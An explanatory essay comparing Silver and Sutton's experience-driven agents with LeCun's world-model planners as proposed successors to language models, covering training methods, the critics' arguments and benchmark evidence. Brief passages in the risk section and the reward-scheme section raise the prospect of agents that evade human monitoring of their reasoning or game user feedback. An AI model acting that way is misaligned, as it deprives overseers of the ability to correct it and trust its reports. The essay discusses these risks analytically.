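# Experience-driven agents and learned world models as proposed successors to language models

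## How language models are trained, and what a successor would change

Experience-driven agents and learned world models are two proposed successors to language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict the next piece of human-written text, and it is still called a language model whatever further training it receives. David Silver and Richard Sutton, both known for their work on learning by trial and error, expect language models to be overtaken by agents that gain most of their ability by acting in an environment and observing the results. Yann LeCun, known for the neural networks that changed image recognition, expects the successors to be machines that predict the outcomes of possible actions and choose the action whose predicted outcome best meets their objectives. All three have founded companies or laboratories to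 build the systems they describe.

### From predicting text to passing tests

Training starts with pretraining, the largest stage. Developers collect text, split it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. For each prediction, the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the text runs "She put the kettle on the" and the next word is "stove". An untrained network might give "stove" a probability of 0.001. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that number, about 6.9. At a probability of 0.5, it would be about 0.7. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights (its billions of adjustable numbers) to reduce the penalty. Researchers call this method self-supervised because the correct answers come from the text itself, so nobody has to label it. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*,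 put the training text of a language model at about ten trillion tokens, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day.

The network writes by picking a token from its probabilities, adding it to the text and running again. This works because a vocabulary is a finite list. Dawid and LeCun (2023) point out in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that nobody knows how to do the same for the next frame of a video, because there are far too many possible frames to assign a probability to each. Much of LeCun's alternative is a response to that difficulty.

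Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text rather than to answer questions, so when given an exam question it may write another question. Developers correct this partly with preference training. For example, a user might ask how to get red wine out of a carpet, and the model writes two replies. One recommends blotting with cold water, and the other digresses into the chemistry of dyes. A human rater picks the first. Developers use many thousands of such choices to train another network, the reward model, to score replies roughly as the raters would. They then adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. This process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

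In this procedure, the rater decides whether advice on removing a carpet stain is good before anyone has followed it. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 paper by Silver and Sutton, criticizes such scores as "human prejudgement". They object to the timing of the judgement rather than to human involvement. If a user reports the next day that the stain has gone, Silver and Sutton count that feedback as a grounded reward, meaning one measured from what an action brought about.

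Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards replaces the rater with a program. For example, the model might be asked to write a function that returns the median of a list. The program runs the function against five hidden tests and gives a reward of 1 if all five pass and 0 otherwise. If the model makes sixteen attempts and three pass, training makes the choices in those three more likely and the choices in the other thirteen less likely. No person has to show the model how to compute a median, or even know a good way to do it.

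Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind. It began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs that human mathematicians had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. They say it was the first program to win a medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The human proofs are about 0.1 per cent of that data, but they came first, and their share alone does not measure how much the later learning depended on them.

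A pass or fail result gives a model little information to learn from. Dawid and LeCun estimate that reinforcement learning yields a few bits of information on some samples, while self-supervised prediction yields millions per sample, though the second figure suits video better than text. This is one reason developers pretrain models before applying reinforcement learning. A model that already writes plausible code will pass some tests by luck and can learn from those successes, whereas a network that emits random characters would almost always fail.

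### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward. The agent is what learns and acts, and the environment is everything it acts on. A state is the situation the agent faces, an action is something it can do there, and a policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, often with some randomness. After each action, the reward function computes the reward from what happened.

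Take a robot in an office building with a parcel to deliver. Climbing a ramp drains its battery, for a reward of −1. Crossing the hall earns 0. Handing over the parcel earns 10. It could also stay where it is and sort letters, for a reward of 2 at every step. To compare the two courses it needs a single number for a whole run of rewards, and the standard choice is the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

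Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, delivering the parcel gives −1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 7.1. Three steps of sorting letters give 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42, so the robot should deliver the parcel. With γ = 0.5, the totals are 1.5 and 3.5, so it should sort letters. The designer chooses γ, which sets how far ahead the agent looks, separately from the reward function, and changing γ alone can change what the agent does.

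The value function is the agent's learned estimate of the return to expect from a given state. If the robot always delivers the parcel and γ = 0.9, the true value at the top of the ramp is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the true value at the bottom is −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. Because each value depends on the next reward and the value of the next state, the agent can learn before it sees the final outcome. Suppose the robot initially estimates the value at the bottom as 5. It climbs the ramp, receives the reward of −1, reaches a state it values at 9, and moves its estimate from 5 part of the way towards 7.1. Sutton published this method, called temporal-difference learning, in 1988, and he and Silver recount that it led to superhuman play in backgammon.

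Reward and value are easy to confuse. The reward function defines what counts as success, and a designer writes it or takes it from some measurement. The value function is the agent's own forecast of success, which can be wrong.

These terms fit a language model too. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the network is the policy. In preference training, an episode may last a single reply, with the reward model's score given at the end. Silver and Sutton remark that this kind of training could do without value functions because a human expert's judgment replaced the machine's own estimate of how things would turn out.

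### Acting from a policy and planning with a world model

An agent can choose its actions in two ways. It can go directly from state to action, relying on what its weights have absorbed about consequences from earlier trials. A slide by LeCun (2022) describes a policy module of this kind as one that "computes an action reactively". It can also plan, which requires a world model, a learned predictor of what follows from a given state and action. The agent predicts where each of several action sequences would lead, scores the outcomes, carries out the first step of the best sequence, then observes the new state and plans again. Control engineers have long used this method, usually with equations of motion they wrote by hand, and call it model-predictive control.

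If the ramp is wet, a robot that learned its policy on dry ramps will drive up, slip, and need several falls before its policy changes. A robot with a world model that covers wet surfaces can predict the slip, compare it with the predicted outcome of taking the lift, and take the lift without ever having fallen. This advantage depends on the prediction being right. A planner looks for the sequence of actions with the best predicted score, so if the world model wrongly predicts that a dangerous manoeuvre will score well, the planner will tend to choose it.

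According to Meta, LeCun's former employer, the world model in his design forecasts and also fills in facts about the present that the senses have missed. The design scores outcomes with a cost, which is arithmetically a reward with its sign reversed. LeCun nonetheless presents planning as an alternative to reinforcement learning. Dawid and LeCun's reason is that the cost function is known in advance, and the system can use the model to compute an action's cost without taking the action. In his 2024 slides, LeCun recommends model-predictive control over reinforcement learning, which he would use only when a plan fails to produce the predicted outcome.

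The two camps are closer than the slides make them look. Silver and Sutton also want agents with world models, including models that predict reward, and Sutton worked on planning with such models as early as 1990. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, Javed says that agents should learn from simulators, "but simulators they make themselves". Both camps want agents that plan, and they differ more over where an agent's data comes from and who sets its objective.

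### A language-model agent in 2026

The language models that both proposals aim to succeed imitate text mainly during the pretraining stage. A frontier system in 2026, one of the most capable available, has also gone through heavy reinforcement learning, much of it on verifiable rewards in programming and mathematics, and it works through tools such as a web browser, a file system and a command line. A user might ask it to repair a fault in a large program. It reads the relevant files, writes out some reasoning, edits the code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, sometimes for hours without a person stepping in. The Indian Express' *Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet against today’s AI models* also calls reinforcement learning vital to training the models behind Claude and ChatGPT.

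Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that language models first learned to use tools largely from human examples, while later systems relied increasingly on execution feedback, where the model runs code and observes the result. They also pointed to prototype agents that operated a computer through the same screen and controls as a person. Developers therefore already train language models on some of the experience that Silver and Sutton call for.

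Sutton also objects that language models don't keep learning after training. When a model is talking to people, he says in the Sequoia Capital interview, "the weights never change". His interviewer replied that assistants store memories of their users and adapt within a conversation, but this didn't change his view. His paper with Silver defines learning more broadly. A footnote allows a reinforcement-learning algorithm to adapt "by any means", including changes to the model's weights or adjustment within its context (the text currently available to it). By that definition, an agent that reads an error message and changes its approach is already learning from experience in a small way, though on Sutton's stricter view it has learned nothing that will last beyond the task unless someone saves its notes.

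### The two proposals and their backers

Silver and Sutton propose agents that learn mostly from experience, over long continuous streams, with actions and rewards grounded in their environment. These agents may reason in ways unlike human thought. Silver, who compares human data to a fossil fuel, left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1bn at a valuation of $5.1bn, according to City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, describes the plan as building superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for their work on reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with Javed. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, reports that their long-term aim is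 an agent that runs on 20 watts. City AM reports that Silver's agents will train in simulated environments, whereas Sutton told Sequoia Capital that any simulation of the world is "microscopic" beside the real thing.

LeCun's 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes machines whose behaviour comes from "intrinsic objectives" and not from external rewards, as quoted in a summary of the same title by Wollowski (2024), a university lecturer. In this objective-driven architecture, an agent searches for the actions whose predicted outcome best meets its objectives, some of which are there purely for safety. Its world model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract representation of what comes next and leaves out unpredictable detail, such as the exact movement of every leaf in a video of a tree. LeCun, a 2018 Turing Award winner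 and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, now pursues this approach at his company AMI Labs. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he grants that language models excel at predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, but says that most information in the real world is much less predictable.

### Why the method matters for risk

Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, are often about a particular kind of AI system. Older arguments concern an agent that maximises a fixed reward, and the standard example is a machine that turns the planet into paperclips. Many later ones concern language models, as do many of the safety methods now in use. Preference training shapes how a model behaves towards people. Monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it acts works only while people can read that reasoning, and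 only to the extent that it reflects what the model will do. Silver and Sutton concede that moving away from human data and human modes of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret, and that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to intervene. If they are right about where the field is heading, some of today's safety methods will be useful only for a limited time.

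In September 2026 LeCun responded to a call by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to slow the development of frontier models. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports his argument that language models are too limited to lead to human-like intelligence, and so are not a plausible route to the catastrophe Amodei fears. His conclusion is in the title of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. But that conclusion also requires that whatever system does reach human-like intelligence be safe, and LeCun himself wrote in his 2024 slides that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains. His case for the safety of such a system rests on the safety terms in the cost function of his own design, which he calls immutable.

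## The arguments that language models will be superseded, and how they have fared

LeCun's answer to Amodei depends on the claim that language models cannot reach human-like intelligence. He has defended that claim for years, and Silver and Sutton have come to a similar conclusion for different reasons. Some of their arguments lead to predictions that can be tested against benchmark results up to September 2026. Others concern learning in the physical world or after deployment, and the same benchmarks provide little evidence about either.

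### Compounding errors

One slide of LeCun's 2024 lecture holds his best-known argument. Suppose that each token a language model writes has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer n tokens long is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e = 0.01, the model goes wrong at one token in a hundred. An answer of 100 tokens, roughly a paragraph, is then correct with probability 0.37. At 1,000 tokens, the probability falls to about 1 in 23,000. LeCun concluded that language models of this kind are "doomed" and that the fault is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

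The formula assumes that every token carries the same independent risk of error, but errors can cluster. If a model misinterprets one question in ten, gets every tenth token wrong in those answers, and makes no errors in the rest, its average error rate is one token in a hundred. Yet nine in ten of its answers are correct, whether they run to 1,000 tokens or 10,000.

The formula also makes every wrong turn final. Let c be the probability, at each token, that a text which has gone wrong gets back on track. If p is the probability that the text is on track at one token, the probability at the next is

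p(1 − e) + (1 − p)c

and over a long text this settles at c/(c + e). With e = 0.01 and c = 0.05 it settles at 0.83, however long the text runs. Setting c to zero brings back LeCun's formula.

A model can recover from a wrong step because its earlier output becomes part of its input as it writes. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview for his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel describes a model that tries one approach to a mathematics problem, writes that this was the wrong way to think about it, and starts again. LeCun's formula would count that answer as wrong from the first wrong step.

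Recovering from a mistake depends on noticing it and being able to undo it. When an agent edits a program, a failed test exposes the mistake. A history essay has no comparable check for a wrong date, and an agent can't recall an email it has already sent. When mistakes are hard to detect or undo, c is close to zero and the formula is more accurate.

In his slides, LeCun also criticizes language models for doing a constant number of computational steps between input and output. The number is constant for each token, but a model that writes more tokens before its final answer does more computation. Silver and Sutton, who are also critics of language models, grant that a model can carry out arbitrary algorithms by adding tokens to its own context. The formula treats length only as a risk, but these models also use longer outputs to solve hard problems.

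The closest test of the argument comes from METR, a research organisation that ranks tasks by how long a skilled person needs for them. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. It found that horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

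LeCun's slide gives no value for e, so no result can contradict the formula itself, but e would now have to be far below 0.01. Patel notes in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, his written reply to Sutton, that a single training attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens. At e = 0.01, an attempt of 10,000 tokens would succeed about twice in 10⁴⁴ tries. To succeed half the time, it would need an e of about 0.00007. Either developers have cut the error rate that far, or models recover from most of their errors. Either would count as a fix, and the models still write one token at a time, as far as their developers have disclosed.

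A 16-hour horizon on METR's measure means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours, which is a low success rate for anyone who wants to hand over a job. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which are mostly software work that a program can score. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR describes a correction that cut recent models' values by up to 20 per cent.

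Long tasks also remain harder than short ones. If failures arrived at a constant rate per minute of task, a model with a 16-hour horizon would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens, and it may well be roughly right. But the record contradicts his claim that only a major redesign could move the limit.

### A child's eyes and a text corpus

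In his second argument, LeCun compares the amount of data in a language model's training text with the amount a small child takes in through sight. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. LeCun counts two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about ten bytes a second, which gives a total of 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes. The training text is ten trillion tokens at two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The child has therefore received 58 times as much data, which LeCun's slide rounds down to 50. LeCun adds that a child receives more data than the training text contains within 300 hours, and his inputs give 278.

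The arithmetic is sound, and a somewhat larger corpus would not change the result. Matching the child would take about 580 trillion tokens, while Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion, the figure Patel uses in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview from October 2025.

LeCun's byte count measures the capacity of the optic nerve, which is a poor guide to how much there is to learn. By his estimate, a baby who stares at a white ceiling for an hour takes in 72 gigabytes, while the plain text of a physics textbook, which condenses centuries of observations, takes up perhaps one or two megabytes. LeCun's own JEPA architecture is designed to discard much of the visual input. Children blind from birth receive no visual input, yet they learn to talk and reason through hearing and touch.

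A child also starts with something inherited. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, argues this from animals in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), an essay on the Sutton interview. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, and Karpathy thinks an animal could not learn that from scratch so quickly. He concludes that evolution has already done much of the training and that DNA carries the result.

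In conversation with Karpathy, Patel objected that DNA is far too small to store the strength of every connection in a brain. He put the human genome at three gigabytes, though at two bits per base it is less than one. He saw what evolution supplies as more a way of learning than a stock of knowledge. Karpathy largely agreed.

If Patel is right, the child has both richer data than the language model and a better method of learning from it, and LeCun's comparison does not show which difference matters. His everyday examples have the same weakness. A 17-year-old learns to drive in 20 hours of practice, and a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table at the first attempt. These examples suggest that current systems lack something, but they do not show that video would supply it.

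Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun repeated the comparison at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, still holding that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. METR's software tasks cannot show whether he is right, because a system could do well on all of them without being able to load a dishwasher.

### Finite data and the ceiling on imitation

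LeCun thinks text is the wrong kind of data, whereas Silver and Sutton think the useful part of it is running out. In April 2025 they wrote that developers in mathematics, coding and science had already used most of the data sources that could improve a strong model, or soon would. They added that progress from imitating human data alone was "demonstrably slowing", though they cited no measurement of the slowdown.

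Silver and Sutton also argue that the quality of human data would limit agents even if the supply were endless. Human data contains only what humans already know, so it can't include a theorem that nobody has proved. Human raters add another limit, because a strategy they fail to appreciate earns no reward. An agent that learned from human thinking 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by running experiments, which an agent that only imitates does not do.

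This ceiling is looser than it appears, because predicting a text can take more knowledge than its author had. A medical case report might open with symptoms that three doctors could not explain and end with what the surgeon found. To predict the ending from the opening, the network has to make a better diagnosis than the doctors did. Pretraining therefore provides some information about real outcomes, but only those that people happened to write down, and the network cannot obtain further test results.

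Developers have tried to add to the supply of training data with synthetic data, which programs or other models generate. Silver and Sutton expect a strong agent to outgrow any fixed procedure for producing it. Sutton told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that using synthetic data was "just a big mistake". Javed explained that a person still has to decide what good synthetic data looks like. To train a drone to navigate by echolocation, as a bat does, experts must first work out what it should learn from, which would be unnecessary if the drone learned from its own flights.

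The interviewers raised self-driving cars as a counterexample, since several newer companies train mainly in simulation and then adjust to real roads. Javed responded by asking how many engineers it took to build the simulator and to keep fixing it when it failed to match the road. This is a fair point about cost, but in making it he concedes that the method works for problems valuable enough to justify paying the engineers. Those may include most of the problems AI companies want to sell solutions to.

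Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards offers another way round the shortage. The model generates its own attempts, so the amount of training data no longer depends on how much people have written. But people still have to create the tasks, so good tasks become the scarce resource instead of good text. Patel, putting Sutton's case as strongly as he can, describes the training environments as playgrounds that people furnish to teach particular skills. Karpathy concedes that frontier models in general also depend on human work, since people write the pretraining text, curate the examples for later training and tune the mix of reinforcement-learning environments.

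Sutton interprets this episode in terms of his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, in which he argued that, over decades of AI research, general methods that improve with more computation, chiefly search and learning, have beaten methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. Many language-model researchers treat the essay as a justification for making their models bigger. Sutton is less sure, and told Sequoia Capital that language models are both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they used enormous amounts of computation but depend on a finite internet.

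Patel accepts that human data is finite but denies that this makes language models a dead end. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, compared pretraining data to fossil fuels in a talk, and Patel borrows the comparison. He argues that nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels without using coal in between.

### Goals and ground truth

Sutton's most basic objection, which does not depend on the amount of data, is that language models have neither a goal nor ground truth, his term for what shows a belief to be right or wrong. A forecaster who predicts rain gets ground truth from the next day's weather. When a language model replies to someone, Sutton told Patel, it gets no indication of whether that was the right thing to say, and without a goal, no reply is better than any other.

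Sutton follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that language models do have a goal, predicting the next token. Sutton rejected this because the predictor has no influence on the tokens that arrive. He also denied that such a model understands the world, arguing that it can predict what a person would say, which is different from predicting what will happen.

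Patel pointed out that a model, when asked, can give a sensible forecast of what a user is likely to say next. Sutton replied that the model would not be surprised if the user said something else, and would not change as a result. That is a fair description of a model in use, whose weights stay fixed, but a less fair one of pretraining, where a bad prediction does change the weights. For pretraining, Sutton has to rely on his other complaint, that the text was never a response to anything the model did.

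When Patel raised reinforcement learning and language models' gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton made an exception for mathematics. He told Patel that mathematics involves computing consequences and that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, whereas the empirical world has to be learned. He told Sequoia Capital that in mathematics and board games the rules already determine what each move leads to, so the system doesn't have to learn a model of its surroundings.

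Much current training supplies both a goal and ground truth. A test suite, for example, gives a programming agent a goal and shows when it has failed, and Silver and Sutton's paper treats such feedback as a step towards experience. "No goal and no ground truth" is a defensible description of a language model straight after pretraining, but not of a frontier model's later training. It also describes a frontier model's ordinary conversations with users, where the model usually gets no information about how its advice turned out.

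In his written reply, Patel went further and called imitation "short horizon RL" (reinforcement learning), in which the episode lasts one token and the reward depends on how well the model predicted it. This stretches the term, because an agent in reinforcement learning learns only how well its own choice did, while a network in pretraining is shown the correct token every time. The network's guess also has no effect on what comes next, which was Sutton's original objection.

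Patel's stronger point is that pretraining makes reinforcement learning possible. Suppose a task on a website takes 20 correct clicks in a row, with ten options each time. An agent that clicks at random succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts, so in practice it never gets a reward to learn from. If pretraining has made it choose correctly 80 per cent of the time, it succeeds about once in 87 attempts and can begin to learn.

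At OpenAI, Karpathy worked on an agent that operated web pages by keyboard and mouse, as part of a project named Universe. He told Patel that the project was far too early, because an agent pressing keys at random almost never gets a reward and wastes vast amounts of computation. Developers now train agents for similar tasks on top of language models, and he considers these agents far more competent. He calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for the process that gave zebras legs and the ability to use them.

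Sutton does not deny that human knowledge can help at the start, but he told Patel that in practice using it has always turned out badly, because researchers get attached to the human-knowledge approach and are then overtaken by methods that scale. He said the psychological part of this explanation was speculation. His best evidence comes from Go. AlphaGo, which Google DeepMind first trained on human games, beat the best human players. AlphaZero, which learned only by playing itself, was better still.

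Patel draws the opposite conclusion from the same two systems, because AlphaGo was superhuman even though it started from human data. Patel suggests that at sufficient scale, human data stops helping much but isn't necessarily harmful. Karpathy doubts that Go can settle anything about the wider world, because it is a simple, closed environment, in effect a harder version of tic-tac-toe. I think neither reply explains much about why AlphaZero came out ahead, and Karpathy himself gives part of an explanation that favours Sutton.

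He told Patel that pretraining both fills the network with knowledge and builds the internal machinery for solving problems. He thinks the knowledge may be holding models back, because they rely on it too much and do poorly when a task differs from anything on the internet. He would like to remove most of the knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

The two sides also disagree about how people learn. Patel believes that children learn by imitation. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so learners have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted Henrich's account but called such learning a small layer on top of prediction and trial and error, which humans share with squirrels. Karpathy agrees with Sutton that animals aren't given the correct movement for each muscle, even when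 they watch a demonstration, whereas pretraining gives a model the correct token. But he doesn't think that engineers have to copy animals.

### What the benchmark gains count against

Among the tests relevant to these arguments, scores have risen most sharply in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025 and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent in September 2026.

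The two scores come from different versions of the test. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI (June 2026) corrected errors that affected 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and the tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. The corrections cannot explain much of the rise. Even if errors had made two fifths of the original problems unanswerable, the best score in 2025 would have been under 10 per cent on the remaining problems.

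The success of language models at code and mathematics counts most heavily against LeCun. His 2024 slides listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and using tools such as search engines and calculators among the things language models are not good for. The list described the models of the time, but the same slides said that language models could not approach human-level intelligence and needed a major redesign. He has since granted that they excel at code and mathematics, and he now bases his argument on the less predictable world outside those fields. That narrower claim may be correct, but it is much harder to test with existing benchmarks, and he did not limit his compounding-error argument in this way when he made it.

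The result is harder to interpret for Silver and Sutton's argument, because the gains came with a great deal of reinforcement learning. They wrote in April 2025, before most of the rise, that the move to experience might already have begun in language models. One of their examples was DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose researchers rewarded a model for correct solutions and reported that it developed its own problem-solving strategies. Imitation on its own may well have slowed as they predicted, since no leading developer now relies on it alone.

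Patel and Karpathy would have predicted the same gains, however, because they expected reinforcement learning to work well on top of a pretrained model, as it has. Developers have not published enough to show how much of the improvement came from pretraining, from reinforcement learning and from the amount of computation used, and researchers still dispute how much reinforcement learning adds to what a pretrained model could already do. The record does weaken the argument that a shortage of human text will slow the progress of language models as a whole, because any shortage during this period had no visible effect.

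The FrontierMath results do not refute the argument that language models are limited to human knowledge. The people who set the problems know the answers, so a near-perfect score shows that a model matches a group of specialists, not that it has surpassed them. The results are also consistent with Sutton's position, because he had already made an exception for mathematics. METR's software tasks are close to the same exception because they are scored automatically.

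Neither Sutton nor Silver has changed his view much since. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models are "an amazing scientific breakthrough" in the use of language. He estimated that language use makes up 20 to 25 per cent of intelligence, but did not explain how he arrived at that figure. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Silver considers language models fundamentally limited because they build on human knowledge, and that he wants a system that discovers "the foundations of all knowledge" for itself. The same article says that some researchers at Google DeepMind, and many at OpenAI and Anthropic, still believe language models can advance much further.

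Some people who helped build the current systems share part of his doubt. The Decoder names Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models and left to found his own company. He considers continual learning one of the last missing pieces. Like Silver, Sutton and LeCun, he now has a commercial reason to think that the large laboratories have missed something, though he presumably left because he already thought so.

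Two months after defending reinforcement learning on language models against Sutton, Patel too had become less comfortable with it. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build environments to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argued that this way of training would be "doomed" if a system that learns as people do were close, since such a system would pick up those skills on the job. He was criticising people who expect human-level AI soon and expect it to come from scaling up this training.

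Nobody has yet compared an agent that learned without human text to a pretrained model on the same programming and research tasks, with a similar amount of computation. That comparison would decide between Sutton and his critics. AlphaZero provided the equivalent for Go, which has a short set of rules and a winner in every game.

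## Agents that learn from experience: Silver and Sutton's design

AlphaZero found strategies for chess and Go that changed how people play, but it could only play board games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton describe a similar limit in other reinforcement learning of that period. Agents mastered backgammon, StarCraft II and data-centre cooling, all tasks with a clear reward that a simulator could represent, but not open-ended problems in the real world. Language models then learned from human text to handle a far wider range of tasks, but Silver and Sutton argue that AI lost the ability to discover knowledge for itself in the process. They want agents that have both this range and the ability to make discoveries, and they describe four features such agents would have. The essay contains no new experiments, and its evidence comes from systems that existed in April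 2025, chiefly AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1.

### Long streams and actions in the world

Language models mostly work in episodes, in which a user asks something and the model replies, perhaps after some reasoning and a few tool calls. Silver and Sutton object that little carries over from one episode to the next and that the agent pursues only results within the current one. They propose a long stream of experience instead, in which an agent follows one person's health or one student's progress for months or years and accepts a loss today for a larger gain later.

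Suppose a student of Spanish asks an agent what a sentence means. If the agent's episode ends with its reply, it should translate the sentence. But if its reward is the student's exam result in three months, it might do better to give a hint and let the student struggle, even if that annoys the student.

To learn from rewards that arrive months later, an agent needs a discount factor very close to 1. With one step a day and γ = 0.9, an exam 90 days away has a weight of 0.9⁹⁰, or about 0.00008, so the agent would in effect ignore it. With γ = 0.999, the weight is 0.91. The agent must also work out which of the ninety lessons produced the result. Value functions help with that, and Silver and Sutton call for new ways to estimate them from streams that have not ended. A separate obstacle is that a network that learns for months tends to overwrite what it learned earlier.

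The second feature concerns what the agent can do and perceive. Silver and Sutton call text dialogue "human-privileged" because it suits people but is unlike the way animals interact with their surroundings, through senses and muscles. Their agents would use the same screens and buttons as people when that helps a user follow along, and would run code or send commands to other programs when that works better. A scientific agent could also operate a telescope or a laboratory robotic arm through digital interfaces.

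An agent searching for a stronger alloy would gain a good deal from being able to run experiments. It could heat samples and pull them apart to test the recipe it is least sure about. If it could only read, it would depend on published results, which seldom include failed recipes.

### Rewards that a user can adjust

The third feature is grounded rewards. People can provide these rewards as long as they report what an action led to. Silver and Sutton note in a footnote that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that people are part of that experience.

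They think such signals are plentiful, and list costs, exam results, sales, error rates and energy consumption among many others. An agent could pursue just one of them. In 2021 Silver, Sutton and two colleagues argued in "Reward is enough" that maximising a single reward in a rich environment might produce general intelligence, because success would require so many skills. In their 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton acknowledge that such an agent does not look like an assistant that people could direct towards whatever they want, and they offer a two-level scheme as one possible solution.

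At the lower level, a neural network takes in the agent's exchanges with the user and observations of the environment, and outputs a reward, a single number that the agent learns to increase. At the upper level, the reward network is adjusted according to the user's satisfaction.

In their example, a user asks the agent to "improve my fitness", and the network returns some function of heart rate, sleep and steps. They give no figures, so take the simplest kind of function, a weighted sum:

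r = w₁ × (thousands of steps a day) + w₂ × (hours of sleep) − w₃ × (resting heart rate above 60)

The last term is a penalty because a lower resting heart rate usually goes with better fitness. Suppose the network starts with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and the agent is choosing between a hard plan with a long run before dawn and a gentle one with a walk at lunchtime.

| Plan | Steps (thousands) | Sleep (hours) | Heart rate above 60 | Reward at first | Reward after the complaint |
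|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 14 | 6 | 4 | 16.2 | 16.8 |
| Gentle | 9 | 8 | 6 | 11.8 | 18.4 |

At first the hard plan scores 4.4 points higher than the gentle one, so the agent recommends it. After two weeks the user complains of exhaustion. In response, training at the upper level changes the weights in the reward network to 0.4, 2 and 0.2, and the gentle plan now scores 1.6 points higher. The agent continues to learn from the same three measurements, but it gives more weight to sleep and less to steps.

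The structure is easier to see in symbols. Let φ stand for the reward network's weights, G_φ for the return computed from its rewards, U for the user's satisfaction, and E for an average over what might happen:

lower level: π_φ = the policy that maximises E[G_φ]

upper level: choose φ to maximise E[U] when the agent follows π_φ

The lower problem is nested inside the upper one because nobody can tell how well a set of weights serves the user until an agent has acted on it.

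The scheme needs very little feedback from the user. A watch that measures heart rate once a minute produces 10,080 readings a week, while the user might complain once. Silver and Sutton argue that a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of autonomous learning this way.

A single complaint carries little information, though. In the example it implies only that the hard plan should score below the gentle one, which is true whenever

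5w₁ + 2w₃ < 2w₂

Weights of 0, 1 and 0 satisfy this too, but an agent with those weights would try only to increase the user's sleep. Further complaints would rule these weights out, but each would follow days of bad advice. The network therefore needs a good first guess at what the user means by fitness, and Silver and Sutton do not specify where that guess comes from. The obvious source today is a pretrained language model, in which case human text would still help to set the agent's goals. Silver and Sutton add that the user's feedback can serve as the agent's overall objective, with the weighted sum as a means to it, so it matters whether an agent could learn to game the feedback.

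### Reasoning in something other than words

The fourth feature is that agents plan and reason in ways that do not have to follow human thought. Today's models reason by writing text, and developers have often trained them to imitate human reasoning or rewarded steps that match human examples. Silver and Sutton think human language is highly unlikely to be the best medium for computation.

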